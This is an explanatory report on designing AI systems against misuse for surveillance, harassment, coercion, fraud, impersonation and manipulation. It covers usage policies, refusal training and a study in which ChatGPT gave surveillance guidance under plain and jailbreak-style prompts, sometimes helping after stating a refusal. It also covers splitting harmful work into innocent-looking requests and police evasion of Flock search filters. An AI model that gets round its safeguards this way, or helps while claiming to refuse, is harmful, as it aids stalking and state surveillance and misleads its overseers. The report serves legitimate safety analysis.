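# Designing AI systems that cannot be used to surveil, harass, coerce, defraud, impersonate or manipulate people

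## The six kinds of misuse and the four design choices

General-purpose AI systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude will draft a letter, search the web, write software or sort through documents for almost anyone who asks, including some people who mean to hurt others. The harm-prevention rule requires that an AI system not be usable to surveil, harass, coerce, defraud, impersonate or manipulate people. Companies write parts of this rule into their product terms, and legislators have written parts of it into law. The European Union's AI Act, for example, prohibits eight practices, and *Prohibited practices*, an overview by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists harmful manipulation and deception first.

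Most of the work behind these harms is ordinary. Swindlers and charities both need fluent letters, for example. Netsafe, a New Zealand online safety organisation, pointed out in December 2024 that features people value in AI, such as scale and personalisation, also make some online harms worse. A request or tool that serves both legitimate and harmful ends is called dual-use, and each of the six kinds of misuse closely resembles a legitimate activity.

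### The six verbs and their doubles

Surveilling someone means monitoring where they go, what they do or whom they talk to without their consent. A man who gives a chatbot his former partner's photographs and asks which street she now lives on is surveilling her. Her bank uses a program to check all her payments for odd patterns, but this isn't surveillance because she agreed to fraud screening when she opened the account. The amount of data doesn't determine whether something is surveillance, since the bank probably holds far more data on her than he does.

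Harassment is repeated or coordinated abuse meant to humiliate or frighten a person. An AI agent, which can act through tools such as a browser as well as answer questions, lets one person harass someone on the scale of a crowd. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* prohibits harassment campaigns across several platforms and the bulk reporting of people through abuse-report forms. Legitimate requests that resemble harassment often come from victims, who can enter more abusive text than most harassers write. For example, a victim might paste two hundred vicious messages into a chatbot and ask for a timeline to take to the police.

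Coercion means getting something out of a person by an illegitimate threat. A blackmailer who writes "pay by Friday or I send these pictures to your employer" is coercing, while a lawyer who writes "pay by Friday or my client will sue" is doing routine work. Both letters contain a demand, a deadline and an unpleasant consequence, but they differ in whether the sender has any right to make that demand or carry out that threat.

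Fraud is the use of deceit to obtain money, information or some other advantage. *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that OpenAI banned accounts run by romance scammers and by people posing as a dating agency or as law firms. A company's security team may also write a deceptive email, with a fake invoice attached, to find out which employees click on it, but this is a training exercise because the employer has authorized it.

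Impersonation means passing oneself off as a particular person or organisation. Some of the accounts in the Insurance Journal report, for example, posed as US officials. A comedian who writes a monologue in a president's voice and labels it as satire is not impersonating the president in this sense, because the monologue deceives nobody.

Manipulation is the hardest of the six to define. Roughly, it is influence that bypasses a person's judgement by deceiving them about who is speaking or by exploiting a weakness. A clear case is a covert influence operation, which tries to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described Russian-origin accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel. The institute's website carried copied and misattributed academic work and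 an index of "sovereignty" that was flattering to Russia. The audiences seem to have been small. A health ministry that urges parents to vaccinate their children also chooses its words for effect, and may test them on focus groups first, but it does not hide that it is the source.

The six kinds of misuse overlap in practice. A romance scammer impersonates someone to manipulate and defraud a victim, and may go on to coerce the victim if they have sent intimate pictures.

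### What the two usage policies contain

The oldest tool against such misuse is the usage policy, or acceptable-use policy, a provider's binding terms on what its system may be used for. Websites, employers, schools and public libraries had such policies long before chatbots. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, notes that some libraries forbid patrons to make untraceable guns on the library's 3D printer. OpenAI's changelog starts in February 2021 with a clarification that customers may not build tools that generate tweets and Instagram posts. For a time OpenAI reviewed applications before launch. In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, and in November it also dropped registration and turned to automated and manual monitoring. Klyman compared the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024 and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Harassment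 or abuse appeared in 26 of the policies, but surveillance in only seven. Surveillance has since become more prominent, at least in Anthropic's terms. An early version listed the ban on tracking people without consent under deceptive content, next to fake reviews and pyramid schemes, while the current version has a long section on surveillance.

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, 2026, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed on November 20. The two companies categorize the six kinds of misuse differently.

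| Verb | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Surveil | Section on surveillance, censorship and law enforcement; also privacy and identity rights | "Respect privacy" |
| Harass | Section on cruel, abusive or psychologically harmful conduct | "Protect people" |
| Coerce | No section: extortion is under fraud, intimidation under violence and cruel conduct | No heading: threats and intimidation are under "Protect people" |
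| Defraud | Section on fraudulent, abusive or predatory practices | "Empower people" |
| Impersonate | Sections on disinformation, deceptive campaigns and democratic processes | "Empower people"; use of a person's likeness is under "Respect privacy" |
| Manipulate | Section on deceptive campaigns; manipulative techniques are under fraud | "Empower people" |

Coercion is the exception among the six kinds of misuse, and neither document uses the word. Anthropic lists extortion with scams and phishing, threats to share intimate images under cruel conduct, and sextortion (blackmail with sexual pictures) under children's safety. Intimidation also appears in its ban on suppressing voter turnout. OpenAI puts threats and intimidation on one line with harassment and defamation, and names sextortion only in its rules on young people. A blackmailer who wants money therefore breaks a different Anthropic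 rule from one who wants silence. This probably leaves no large gap, since almost any coercive threat counts as intimidation, but it means there is no single definition of coercion to apply and no single category in which to count it. Anthropic's rules on deception were similarly scattered until recently. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the company gathered them from its sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation into a new one, after finding state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites.

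The texts make exceptions for some legitimate activities that resemble misuse. Anthropic permits tracking that people have agreed to, and gives as examples fraud detection, anti-money-laundering checks and consumer apps that users have opted into. It also exempts journalism, content moderation, anonymised analysis and authorized security research from the surveillance ban, provided nobody uses them for purposes the ban covers. That condition narrows the exception and makes its scope unclear. For example, a reporter who follows the flights of a minister's private jet is doing journalism, but is also tracking a person's property without consent, and the wording doesn't settle whether the exception applies. For impersonation, Anthropic exempts parody, satire and fiction if the author clearly discloses them as such.

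OpenAI has no comparable list and relies mostly on qualifying words. It forbids monitoring or profiling people "without their authorization", which does not prohibit what the bank does. It forbids using someone's likeness without consent where the result could confuse people about authenticity, which allows an obvious spoof, although the same policy elsewhere forbids "impersonation" without any qualifier. OpenAI may also grant a partner an exception for one approved use, and both companies can make separate arrangements with government customers.

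Nearly all these lines depend on consent, disclosure, authorization or purpose, which a request may not reveal. Anthropic, for instance, forbids users to compile a dossier on someone "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm", but a stalker and a process server may type the same request.

### Where each design choice acts

A usage policy binds the user. To bind the machine, developers have four main design choices, and each acts in a different place.

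Refusal happens within the model, which declines all or part of a user's request. Klyman describes how developers usually train models to do this. They filter some unwanted material out of the training data, then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. This makes refusal likely but not guaranteed, and the wording of a request can affect whether the model refuses. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model do what its safeguards should prevent. Studies that Klyman cites got past safeguards with uncommon dialects and appeals to authority. Others removed the trained restraint by fine-tuning, a short round of extra training that some developers sell as a service.

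With a capability limit, the developer removes or disables a function in a product, so that no request to that product can obtain it, however it is worded. For example, a jailbreak cannot make a photo assistant identify people by their faces if the assistant has no means of matching faces to names. The drawback is that everyone loses the function, including blind users who want to know which friend is in a picture.

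The software around the model enforces blocked actions. When an agent sends an email or moves money, the model produces an instruction and other software carries it out. That software can check each step against a fixed rule and block it. Anthropic, for example, requires that in machines that could injure people, the equipment or a separate controller enforce limits on speed, force or dose "independent of model output". The limits therefore still hold if a user persuades the model to exceed them. But someone must specify the forbidden steps in advance, and a fixed rule is no better than the model at distinguishing identical searches made for different purposes.

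In human review, a person in an organisation examines a flagged request, account or decision and has the power to change the outcome. Review can come before the harm, as when Anthropic requires a qualified person to review an AI recommendation about someone's loan, job or medical treatment before anyone acts on it. It can also come afterwards, when staff look at a suspicious account or hear an appeal. The volume of cases limits what reviewers can do. Anthropic (2026) reported on its Transparency Hub that it banned 1.45 million accounts from July to December 2025, or about 7,900 a day. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 165 people working full days, including weekends. Classifiers, programs that divide inputs or outputs into allowed and suspect, therefore have to do much of the sorting. A classifier can block an answer immediately or pass the case to a person.

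### Three meanings of "cannot"

A company that tells the public its system "cannot" be used for stalking might only mean that its terms forbid it. A stalker who uses it anyway breaches the contract, and the company may slow, suspend or close the account if it notices. Klyman argues that corporate users largely comply with such terms because a breach carries legal risk, and that most individuals don't want to do the forbidden things anyway. The harm-prevention rule is about the remaining users, who may misuse the system despite the terms.

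"Cannot" might instead mean that the developer has made stalking difficult. The model usually refuses, a classifier catches many reworded requests, and a reviewer notices repeated attempts. The degree of difficulty changes with every new model and jailbreak. Both companies still forbid users to circumvent their safeguards, which would be largely unnecessary if circumvention were impossible.

In its strongest sense, "cannot" means that stalking, or some necessary part of it, is impossible with this product, because the function is missing or because outside software will never carry out the step. This is also the narrowest claim, since it covers only one product and the stalker can use another. That could be an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter outside the developer's control. Twelve of the 30 developers in Klyman's comparison released their main model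 this way in 2024. Their usage policies had slightly more prohibitions on average than those of the closed developers, but the open-weight developers had few means of seeing what people did with a downloaded copy. The licences for such models rest on copyright law, and it was unclear whether that law covers a model's parameters. For an open-weight model, "cannot" therefore often means only that a contract forbids the misuse, and the contract may be hard to enforce.

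### Harm let through, legitimate use blocked

Any safeguard that has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar will let some harm through and block some legitimate use. When a model declines a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, the error is called over-refusal. Researchers measure it with sets of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

A made-up example shows the trade-off between missing harmful requests and flagging legitimate ones. Suppose that one request in a thousand is harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful, and the classifier catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 legitimate requests. More than nine flags in ten are therefore mistakes, although the classifier is right about 99% of the time. A stricter setting might miss only two harmful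 requests instead of five, but it would wrongly flag more users. A looser setting does the reverse. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that being blocked does not by itself mean a user has broken a rule.

Companies make the same trade-off when they draft their terms, and they resolve it differently. Anthropic used to forbid all lobbying and campaign content, on the ground that nobody knew how AI would affect elections. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) reported complaints that the ban had also limited policy research, civic education and political writing, and narrowed it to deceptive or disruptive uses and voter targeting. According to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026), the November 2026 revision also ended the blanket ban on personalized vote targeting. OpenAI still prohibits political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic therefore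 allows an openly signed leaflet for a town council candidate, while OpenAI's policy, as written, forbids it.

Researchers who test safeguards have a particular grievance because they send harmful requests on purpose. Klyman cites a finding that none of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption from its policy, so testing in good faith could get them banned.

A safeguard can reduce both errors at once only if it has better information, and the information it lacks is mostly about the user. That is the argument for verified access, which means looser safeguards for users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. Anthropic runs such programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, which sets the terms for the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts, prohibits identifying people by their faces except for media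 and accessibility uses that a customer applies for on a special form.

Checking people means collecting data about them. Klyman warned that developers who enforce their policies strictly have to monitor closely what users type, which puts users' privacy at risk if the developers protect the records badly. Under a change due to take effect on July 8, 2026, Anthropic may ask the holder of a flagged account for a scan of a passport or driver's license, a selfie and a template of their facial geometry, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). A spokesperson said that this applies to a small number of people whose accounts Anthropic has flagged but not banned, and gives them a way to appeal. Some of them will be legitimate users whom a classifier flagged by mistake, and they may have to hand over biometric data to clear their accounts.

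## Refusal tested on surveillance requests to ChatGPT

OpenAI trained the model behind ChatGPT to decline some requests by using examples, rather than giving it a list of forbidden requests to check messages against. Trainers collect acceptable requests, such as a landlord asking how to run a credit check on a tenant, and unacceptable ones, such as a landlord asking how to listen in on a tenant. Further training on scored answers to such requests makes the model tend to decline requests that resemble those it had to refuse in training. How well this works on requests nobody anticipated depends on which features of the examples the model learned to associate with refusal. If the word "stalking" appeared mostly in requests it had to refuse, the model may turn away a stalking victim and help a stalker who avoids the word.

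### Inferring intent from text

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, provides a standard for scoring responses. The October 2025 version lists mass surveillance among the harms that the models should never facilitate, and it prohibits giving out private information about people, even if the information is somewhere online. If a user asks for the phone number of Toronto's mayor, the model should give the office line, but it should refuse if the user then asks for her personal cell number. The model can apply this rule without inferring much about the user, because a personal number is private no matter who asks for it.

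Requests for methods are harder because the rules for them depend on intent. The model should refuse a user who states an illicit purpose, even if it would give someone else the same information. If the purpose is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, the model should assume good intent and help. It should never ask about intent in order to decide, presumably because a liar would have an answer ready and everyone else would have to justify themselves. In OpenAI's shoplifting example, the model should give a list of tricks to a shop owner who asks what to look out for, but not to someone who asks how to get away with stealing. A thief could also use the shop owner's list, which OpenAI concedes is not ideal. It treats that use as a breach of its usage policy and can act against the account.

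According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the model can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction, and it rarely has information about the user's intent or how the answer will be used. OpenAI also says its released models depart from the written rules because training can lag behind the rules and cannot cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave unexpectedly when a request looks different.

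### What ChatGPT answered

Hussain and Vincent (2026), two researchers at Simon Fraser University in Canada, tested how ChatGPT responds to surveillance requests in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*. They wrote 110 prompts with help from Anthropic's Claude and entered them on ChatGPT's public website between March 2 and May 17, 2026, without logging in and using a new session for each prompt. Half the prompts were plain instructions that asked for a one-paragraph answer or for code. The other half used adversarial framings from earlier jailbreak research. One person read every answer and recorded whether it gave substantive help, mentioned law or ethics, or suggested a less intrusive alternative.

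ChatGPT gave substantive guidance for 33 of the 55 plain prompts (60%) and 40 of the 55 adversarial ones (73%). Of those 40 answers, 35 included no legal or ethical caution and no alternative. The rates varied widely by subject.

| Category | What the prompts concerned | Prompts | Answers with substantive guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-cutting | Several kinds of surveillance combined | 12 | 11 (92%) |
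| Infrastructure | Camera networks, biometric checkpoints, sensors | 15 | 12 (80%) |
| Individual targeting | Profiling, locating or unmasking people | 17 | 12 (71%) |
| Privacy inference | Deducing health, beliefs or immigration status | 16 | 11 (69%) |
| Code | Software for monitoring or face matching | 17 | 11 (65%) |
| Autonomous planning | Automated monitoring with little human review | 15 | 8 (53%) |
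| Disinformation and censorship | Fabricated news, fake accounts, suppression of speech | 18 | 8 (44%) |

The lower rows fit the idea that ChatGPT refuses when the wording reveals the purpose. A request for fabricated news is openly a request to deceive, but any local government might ask where to put cameras. Among the plain prompts, ChatGPT helped with six of the seven on infrastructure but only four of the eleven on disinformation.

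The top row is harder to explain, since a request that combines several kinds of surveillance should look more suspicious. Hussain and Vincent conclude that the model failed to detect the added risk of the combination. Some of these prompts were questions a human-rights researcher might ask, about how an authoritarian government would use such tools together. This may also have contributed, but twelve prompts are too few to establish the cause.

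A comparison in the paper's appendix gives some support to the idea that models are more likely to answer ambiguous requests. Hussain and Vincent scored the answers with the HarmBench classifier, which labels an answer as harmful only if it is a clear instance of the behavior requested. It flagged 57% of the answers to plain prompts. On the surveillance questions in SocialHarmBench, an earlier test set that excludes requests that could be innocent, the same classifier had flagged 16% of answers from OpenAI's older GPT-4o and 6% from Claude Sonnet 4. The models, prompts and methods all differ, so the gap does not measure the effect of ambiguity alone.

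### Refusals that came with help

Some answers included both a refusal and the help requested. In reply to one plain prompt, ChatGPT said it could not help identify or suppress political dissidents, then described how a government would do so. OpenAI lists this pattern as a violation of its own rules. In its example, a user who wants to build a bomb asks the model to calculate a volume, and the model declines to help with bombs but does the calculation anyway.

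Four other answers stated a refusal but also included computer code. Hussain and Vincent describe the code as narrower than what the prompts requested but still harmful. That seems too strict for at least one answer, in which ChatGPT refused to identify undocumented immigrants and offered a way to compile anonymous totals from court records. OpenAI wants its models to suggest a safer alternative when they refuse, and this answer roughly did that. The human reader counted only one of the four as substantive help. The paper gives no total for answers that both refused and helped, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

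A program that detects refusals by looking for an apology would score all these mixed answers as safe. The automatic graders in this study did better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the human reader on 94% or 95% of the 110 answers, depending on its instructions, and GPT-5 on 85% or 93%. About two-thirds of the answers counted as help, so two graders guessing at that rate would agree about 55% of the time. When the models and the human disagreed, the models had usually counted an answer as help and the human had not. One set of instructions told the graders to count help that followed a refusal, but the paper's methods section and appendix identify different sets as the one that did, so readers can't tell from the figures whether the instruction made a difference. The HarmBench classifier counted 62% of answers as help, compared with the human's 66%. Both found the highest rate for cross-cutting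 requests and the lowest for disinformation, so the order of those two categories is more certain than the exact percentages.

### What the percentages leave open

Hussain and Vincent call their work an exploratory case study, and their percentages describe only 110 prompts. They tried early prompts on ChatGPT, adjusted the style, and kept the adversarial approaches that worked. This is a sensible way to find out what kinds of harmful answers are possible, but it cannot show how often ordinary surveillance requests succeed. They tested no other chatbot, and nobody can repeat the test on the same system because OpenAI's website did not disclose which version of the model was answering.

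The difference between 33 and 40 also doesn't measure what adversarial framing adds, because the two sets of prompts asked for different things. The researchers retried the 22 unsuccessful plain prompts with a fixed adversarial opening, and eight then succeeded. But a model can answer the same prompt differently on different days, so without a retry in plain wording, it is unclear how many of the eight would have succeeded anyway.

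Many of the prompts are ordinary engineering questions, and counting help with them as a failure assumes that ChatGPT should have refused. One was about covering an area with cameras. Another was about monitoring drivers in a vehicle fleet, including for signs of tiredness, which a haulage company might want to do to prevent crashes. Hussain and Vincent acknowledge that surveillance has legitimate uses and that a yes-or-no score cannot capture them. Refusal was more clearly the right answer to other prompts, such as a plain request about covert audio surveillance of apartments. ChatGPT responded to that one with hardware-level guidance, which few lawful users need.

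Much of the guidance is probably available in manuals and forums. The researchers argue that a chatbot can still help by collecting scattered material, fitting it to the user's situation and answering follow-up questions. They argue that this would help an unskilled person or a poorly equipped state more than a surveillance engineer. This is plausible, but they did not compare ChatGPT's answers with what a person could find through a search engine in the same time.

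### The component problem

Even a model that followed OpenAI's rules perfectly could help someone build a surveillance system if they split the work into requests that each looked harmless. Suppose an official wants a list of the residents who attend protests. He needs cameras where people gather, a program that matches faces to identity photographs, and a program that sorts social media posts by political topic. Each part also has ordinary uses. Railways place cameras to avoid blind spots on platforms, photo apps match faces to group family pictures, and companies sort posts to separate complaints from praise. If the official asks about each part in a separate conversation and gives no reason, the model should assume good intent and help with all three. He can then combine the results in a spreadsheet, largely by matching the names in one table with the names in another.

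The harmful purpose does not appear in any of the three conversations, because it depends on whose photographs he loads and what he does with the list. A more capable model would not solve this, since the text lacks the information it needs. OpenAI could train the model to refuse one of the components, but the model would then refuse the railway too, which is over-refusal. OpenAI wants the model to be more permissive with data that users supply. If a user uploads an alumni directory, the model should turn it into a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the data and that other software could do the same job.

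OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who asked the model for malicious code. The model refused these direct requests but provided building blocks that were not inherently malicious, which the developer likely put together elsewhere. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes users, probably in China, who asked for the concept of a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons". The model wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but offered no ideas for collecting it.

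Hussain and Vincent did not test requests split across several conversations. But ChatGPT gave guidance for 11 of their 12 combined requests, so in the spring of 2026 the official might not have needed to split his.

### What account histories reveal

A provider has more information than its model does because it can read a user's past conversations and compare accounts. A purpose that is missing from one request may be obvious from fifty. OpenAI relies on this for what it calls the gray zone, requests such as translations or code edits that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. It looks for patterns of behavior rather than isolated exchanges, partly to avoid disrupting everyday users.

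One of the clearest tests of this approach is a set of account bans that OpenAI announced on February 21, 2025, reported in The Star's *OpenAI bans accounts appearing to work on a surveillance tool* (2025). OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that wrote in Chinese and kept mainland Chinese business hours. Their work included sales pitches for the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to the pitches, this tool analyzed posts on platforms such as X, Facebook and Telegram, looked for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China, and passed its findings to the Chinese authorities. The operators also had ChatGPT proofread claims that their findings had reached Chinese embassies, as well as intelligence agents watching protests in countries such as Germany, Britain and the United States. Another account used ChatGPT to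 debug code that appeared to run the tool.

In the debugging case, account histories revealed a purpose that a single request would have hidden. Marketing departments also use software that collects and analyzes social media posts, and need its bugs fixed. The work was a breach because of its purpose, which was set out in pitches written with the other accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) cites the company's ban on unauthorized monitoring of individuals, including on behalf of governments that seek to suppress rights.

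However, OpenAI banned the accounts only after ChatGPT had debugged the code and written the pitches, and the users kept both. The tool also did not depend on OpenAI to run; its code most often referred to a version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. OpenAI could not determine whether or where anyone had deployed the tool, or verify the claims in the pitches.

The operators made detection easier by describing their purpose to ChatGPT. One had it write what looked like a year-end performance review. A more careful group could have left out the pitches and asked only about the code. OpenAI does not disclose how it first noticed the accounts, and no one can tell from published bans how many similar groups it missed.

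OpenAI reported more requests of this kind in October 2025. It had banned a user who asked for project plans for a social media "probe" that would scan for political, ethnic and religious content, purportedly for a government client. It had also banned a user who asked for a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by Uyghurs whom the authorities considered high-risk. OpenAI could not confirm that any government body had used either system.

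OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister soon afterwards. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT, and OpenAI learned of it because the user had returned to the same account. The user's other reports mentioned locally run Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. The campaign seems to have reached few people, and some of its videos had fewer than ten views.

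ChatGPT also answers people who have no account. Hussain and Vincent sent all 110 of their prompts while logged out, with no memory of earlier conversations, and got guidance for 73. OpenAI may be able to connect such visits by network address or browser, but it has no account to ban.

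## Blocked searches in Flock's license-plate network

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company that sells license-plate cameras to police departments, knows much more about its users than OpenAI, which often cannot tell who is using ChatGPT or why. Officers log in to Flock with their own credentials, and their departments have agreed by contract to use searches only for genuine investigations. But the product is meant to track cars, so Flock cannot block every search that tracks a person. It has to let a detective find a kidnapper's car and stop the same detective from finding his ex-wife's car, even though both searches only require a plate number.

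### How a search works

A Flock camera hangs on a roadside pole and photographs the back of every passing vehicle. Software reads the plate, identifies the make, color and other visible features, and stores this information with the time and place. Flock has installed more than 120,000 cameras since 2017, and they record 20 billion scans a month, according to The Washington Post's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026). About 7,000 police agencies use the system.

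Police can search Flock's network without a warrant. An officer types in a plate number and sees where cameras have recorded it. Without a number, the officer can search for a description, such as a white minivan with bumper stickers. Police can also put a plate on a hot list, and the system alerts them whenever a camera records that car.

Each department owns the data from its cameras and decides whether to share it. To search the whole country through the national lookup feature, a department must open its own cameras to everyone else in it. Three-quarters of Flock's police customers do so, according to the American Civil Liberties Union of Oregon. One officer's search can therefore reach tens of thousands of cameras in states where that officer has no authority.

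This reach also makes the network useful, because stolen cars and fleeing suspects cross city limits. Langley (2026), Flock's founder and chief executive, credited the system in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* with detecting over 1,000 missing people and over 20,000 stolen cars in July 2026. These are the company's own counts, and they don't show how many police would have found anyway, but the benefit is probably large. Rankin and Lauer (2026), in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*, reported for the Associated Press that police also used the cameras to look for the suspect in a fatal shooting at Brown University.

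### What some officers searched for

On May 9, 2025, a sergeant in Johnson County, Texas, searched for a woman's car and gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". The sergeant first searched the previous week's records from 17,684 cameras, then the previous month's records from 83,345 cameras. Some of the cameras were in Illinois and Washington, where the law protects access to abortion. EFF, a digital rights group, obtained the logs and case records.

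The sheriff said the woman's family had feared she would bleed to death, and Flock insisted that she was a missing person and not a suspect. The lead detective's sworn affidavit contradicts them. He described a death investigation of a "non-viable fetus", which began when her partner reported an abortion that had taken place more than two weeks earlier. Deputies asked prosecutors whether they could charge her, and the prosecutors said no. The sergeant wrote a month later that he had feared the partner had hurt her. The sergeant may have had that fear, since the partner later faced charges for assaulting her, but his office was still investigating the abortion.

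Immigration searches are more numerous. In logs from Danville, Illinois, 404 Media, a technology news site, found more than 4,000 lookups that local and state police had made for federal agencies or with a possible immigration focus. That category is broad, so the number of actual immigration searches may be lower. Termite (2026), in *Immigration searches were conducted on Twin Falls Flock network*, later reported that outside agencies had searched the cameras of Twin Falls, Idaho, for immigration purposes at least 631 times in March, May and June 2026. Idaho law allows searches only for crimes, traffic accidents and missing or endangered people, and the city's policy ruled out immigration enforcement. A police lieutenant said that none of these searches found a match in the city's data. The system would have sent any match automatically.

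Other officers used the network for private reasons. The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026) counted at least 50 officers whom authorities had accused or charged over misuse of plate readers. Flock's system was involved in 46 of the cases. In 26 of the 50, investigators said the officers had spied on partners, exes, exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet. Public logs indicate that the police chief of Braselton, Georgia, looked up his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times. State agents arrested him in November 2025, and he died before a trial.

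*The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Institute for Justice, 2026) lists 197 incidents involving license-plate readers. They include mistaken stops as well as misuse by officers, and some involve products from companies other than Flock. The institute is a law firm that is suing cities over the cameras.

### Reasons, blocked words and categories

Flock's software has long prompted officers to enter a reason or a case number, and after the Texas search became public the company announced that every search must include a reason. This gives auditors something to check, but the software accepted almost anything. In its lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia, the Institute for Justice found that "cj", "stolen" and "inv" were the reasons entered for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" without anyone noticing. In Joplin, Missouri, campaigners found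 that 85% of searches had a one-word reason and that officers had linked fewer than 3% to a criminal case. EFF found that more than 80 agencies had entered terms for Romani people as reasons, often with no suspected crime.

A plausible but false search reason is harder to detect than a silly one. A Wisconsin officer admitted to looking up a woman's car and giving "welfare" checks as the reason, according to a criminal complaint cited by The Washington Post. The same reason would be accurate in a search for a missing elderly driver.

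Vague wording isn't necessarily a sign of misuse. 404 Media's *Police Told to Be ‘as Vague as Permissible’* reports that a Houston-area police intelligence center warned police to be vague because it wanted to keep details of investigations out of public records. But if honest officers write only "investigation", a stalker can write it too, and his entry will look like theirs.

In June 2025 Flock began checking the reason an officer gives for a search for certain words. If the reason is connected with immigration enforcement or reproductive care, the software leaves out any network that has the filter on. Flock Safety's *Search Safeguards* (2025) says the filter is automatic in states whose laws clearly forbid such searches, and departments elsewhere can switch it on. The filter would have kept the Texas search, as the sergeant worded it, out of Illinois.

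Flock's filter stops only officers who state a forbidden purpose. According to the ACLU (2026), police soon learned that the system would accept "investigation" or even "hehehe" as the reason for a search. Flock says that it doesn't log prohibited queries. If so, an officer could try "abortion", see the search fail, try "investigation", and leave only the second attempt on record for the protected network. The filter may also block a detective who is investigating threats against an abortion clinic, which would give honest officers another reason to be vague.

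In one search of Twin Falls camera data, the Indiana State Police openly gave the reason as "Immigration (civil/administrative)", and the search went through. A working filter should have blocked it, so either the city had not switched the filter on or the filter failed.

In December 2025, Flock announced that officers would have to choose at least one offense from a menu based on federal crime categories (Thomas, 2025, *Offense Type Dropdown*). The menu prevents gibberish entries and makes searches easier to count. Officers who pick "Other" must type an explanation, but for everyone else a written reason became optional unless their department required it. The ACLU objects that the menu gives officers a list of acceptable purposes to choose from, whether accurate or not. An officer who wants to find his wife can select "stolen vehicle", and if he writes no reason, an auditor has less to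 check than before.

The Texas case shows a further weakness. The sergeant would not have needed to lie, because the sheriff's office had classified the matter as a death investigation, and a category for deaths would have been accurate, though incomplete.

Hot lists work without a typed reason, so a filter that screens typed reasons presumably can't block hot-list searches. EFF warns that departments can tick a box to use a federal list of "immigration violators", and the cameras then check every passing car against it.

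### Limits on sharing

The limits on sharing between states are stronger because they cut off out-of-state officers' access to the cameras, whatever the officers type. Flock Safety disabled national lookup for California agencies in March 2025, and in July it revoked all out-of-state sharing in Virginia after a new state law. 404 Media's *Flock Removes States From National Lookup Tool* reported that agencies in other states could no longer search cameras in Illinois, California or Virginia.

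At first, Flock relied on agencies to follow Illinois law. From June 2024, its software required them to confirm that they would. Flock later ended 47 agencies' access to Illinois data, including some that had made this promise and then searched for forbidden reasons. Flock identified them from the reasons they had entered, so it could not catch agencies that hid their real reasons.

A ban on sharing between states also blocks legitimate searches. Illinois police can't track a kidnapper through the network once he crosses into Indiana, unless they ask the Indiana police for help. But such requests can be used to get around the ban, because a local officer can run a search as a favor to an outsider. The Danville logs contained searches that police described as informal favors to federal agencies. Nor does the ban stop an officer from tracking his ex-wife's car in his own town.

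In August 2026 Flock announced a finer control that lets a city, for example, share its data for violent crimes but not for immigration enforcement. It would block fewer legitimate searches than a complete ban. But the outside officer still declares the offense, so the control brings back the weakness of the menu.

### Case numbers and audit logs

Flock is also making case numbers compulsory. Departments have been able to require them since July 2025, and all police searches must have one by the end of 2026. Emergency searches are exempt, but the system will flag them for review. A case number is harder to fake than a reason because an auditor can look up the case and check whether the plate belongs in it. EFF points out that an officer can still reuse a number from a real case. In Texas, both searches included the death investigation's real case number.

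Any such check depends on the audit log, which records who searched, when, for which plate and why. Every agency whose cameras a search covers keeps a copy. Without these logs, the Texas search and the immigration searches might never have become public. But a log doesn't prevent misuse by itself, and someone has to read it. Norfolk's 230,000 searches come to about 315 a day, which would take a reviewer more than ten hours to check at two minutes each. Some entries give only a brief reason, such as "inv".

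Outsiders have often discovered misuse. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* concludes that internal investigations first uncovered only a few of the dozens of stalking cases it analyzed. Most were discovered after victims complained. Some victims found their own plates on HaveIBeenFlocked.com, which collects logs released under public-records laws. Flock has since made such discoveries harder by letting departments remove the reason and the case number from the logs they release.

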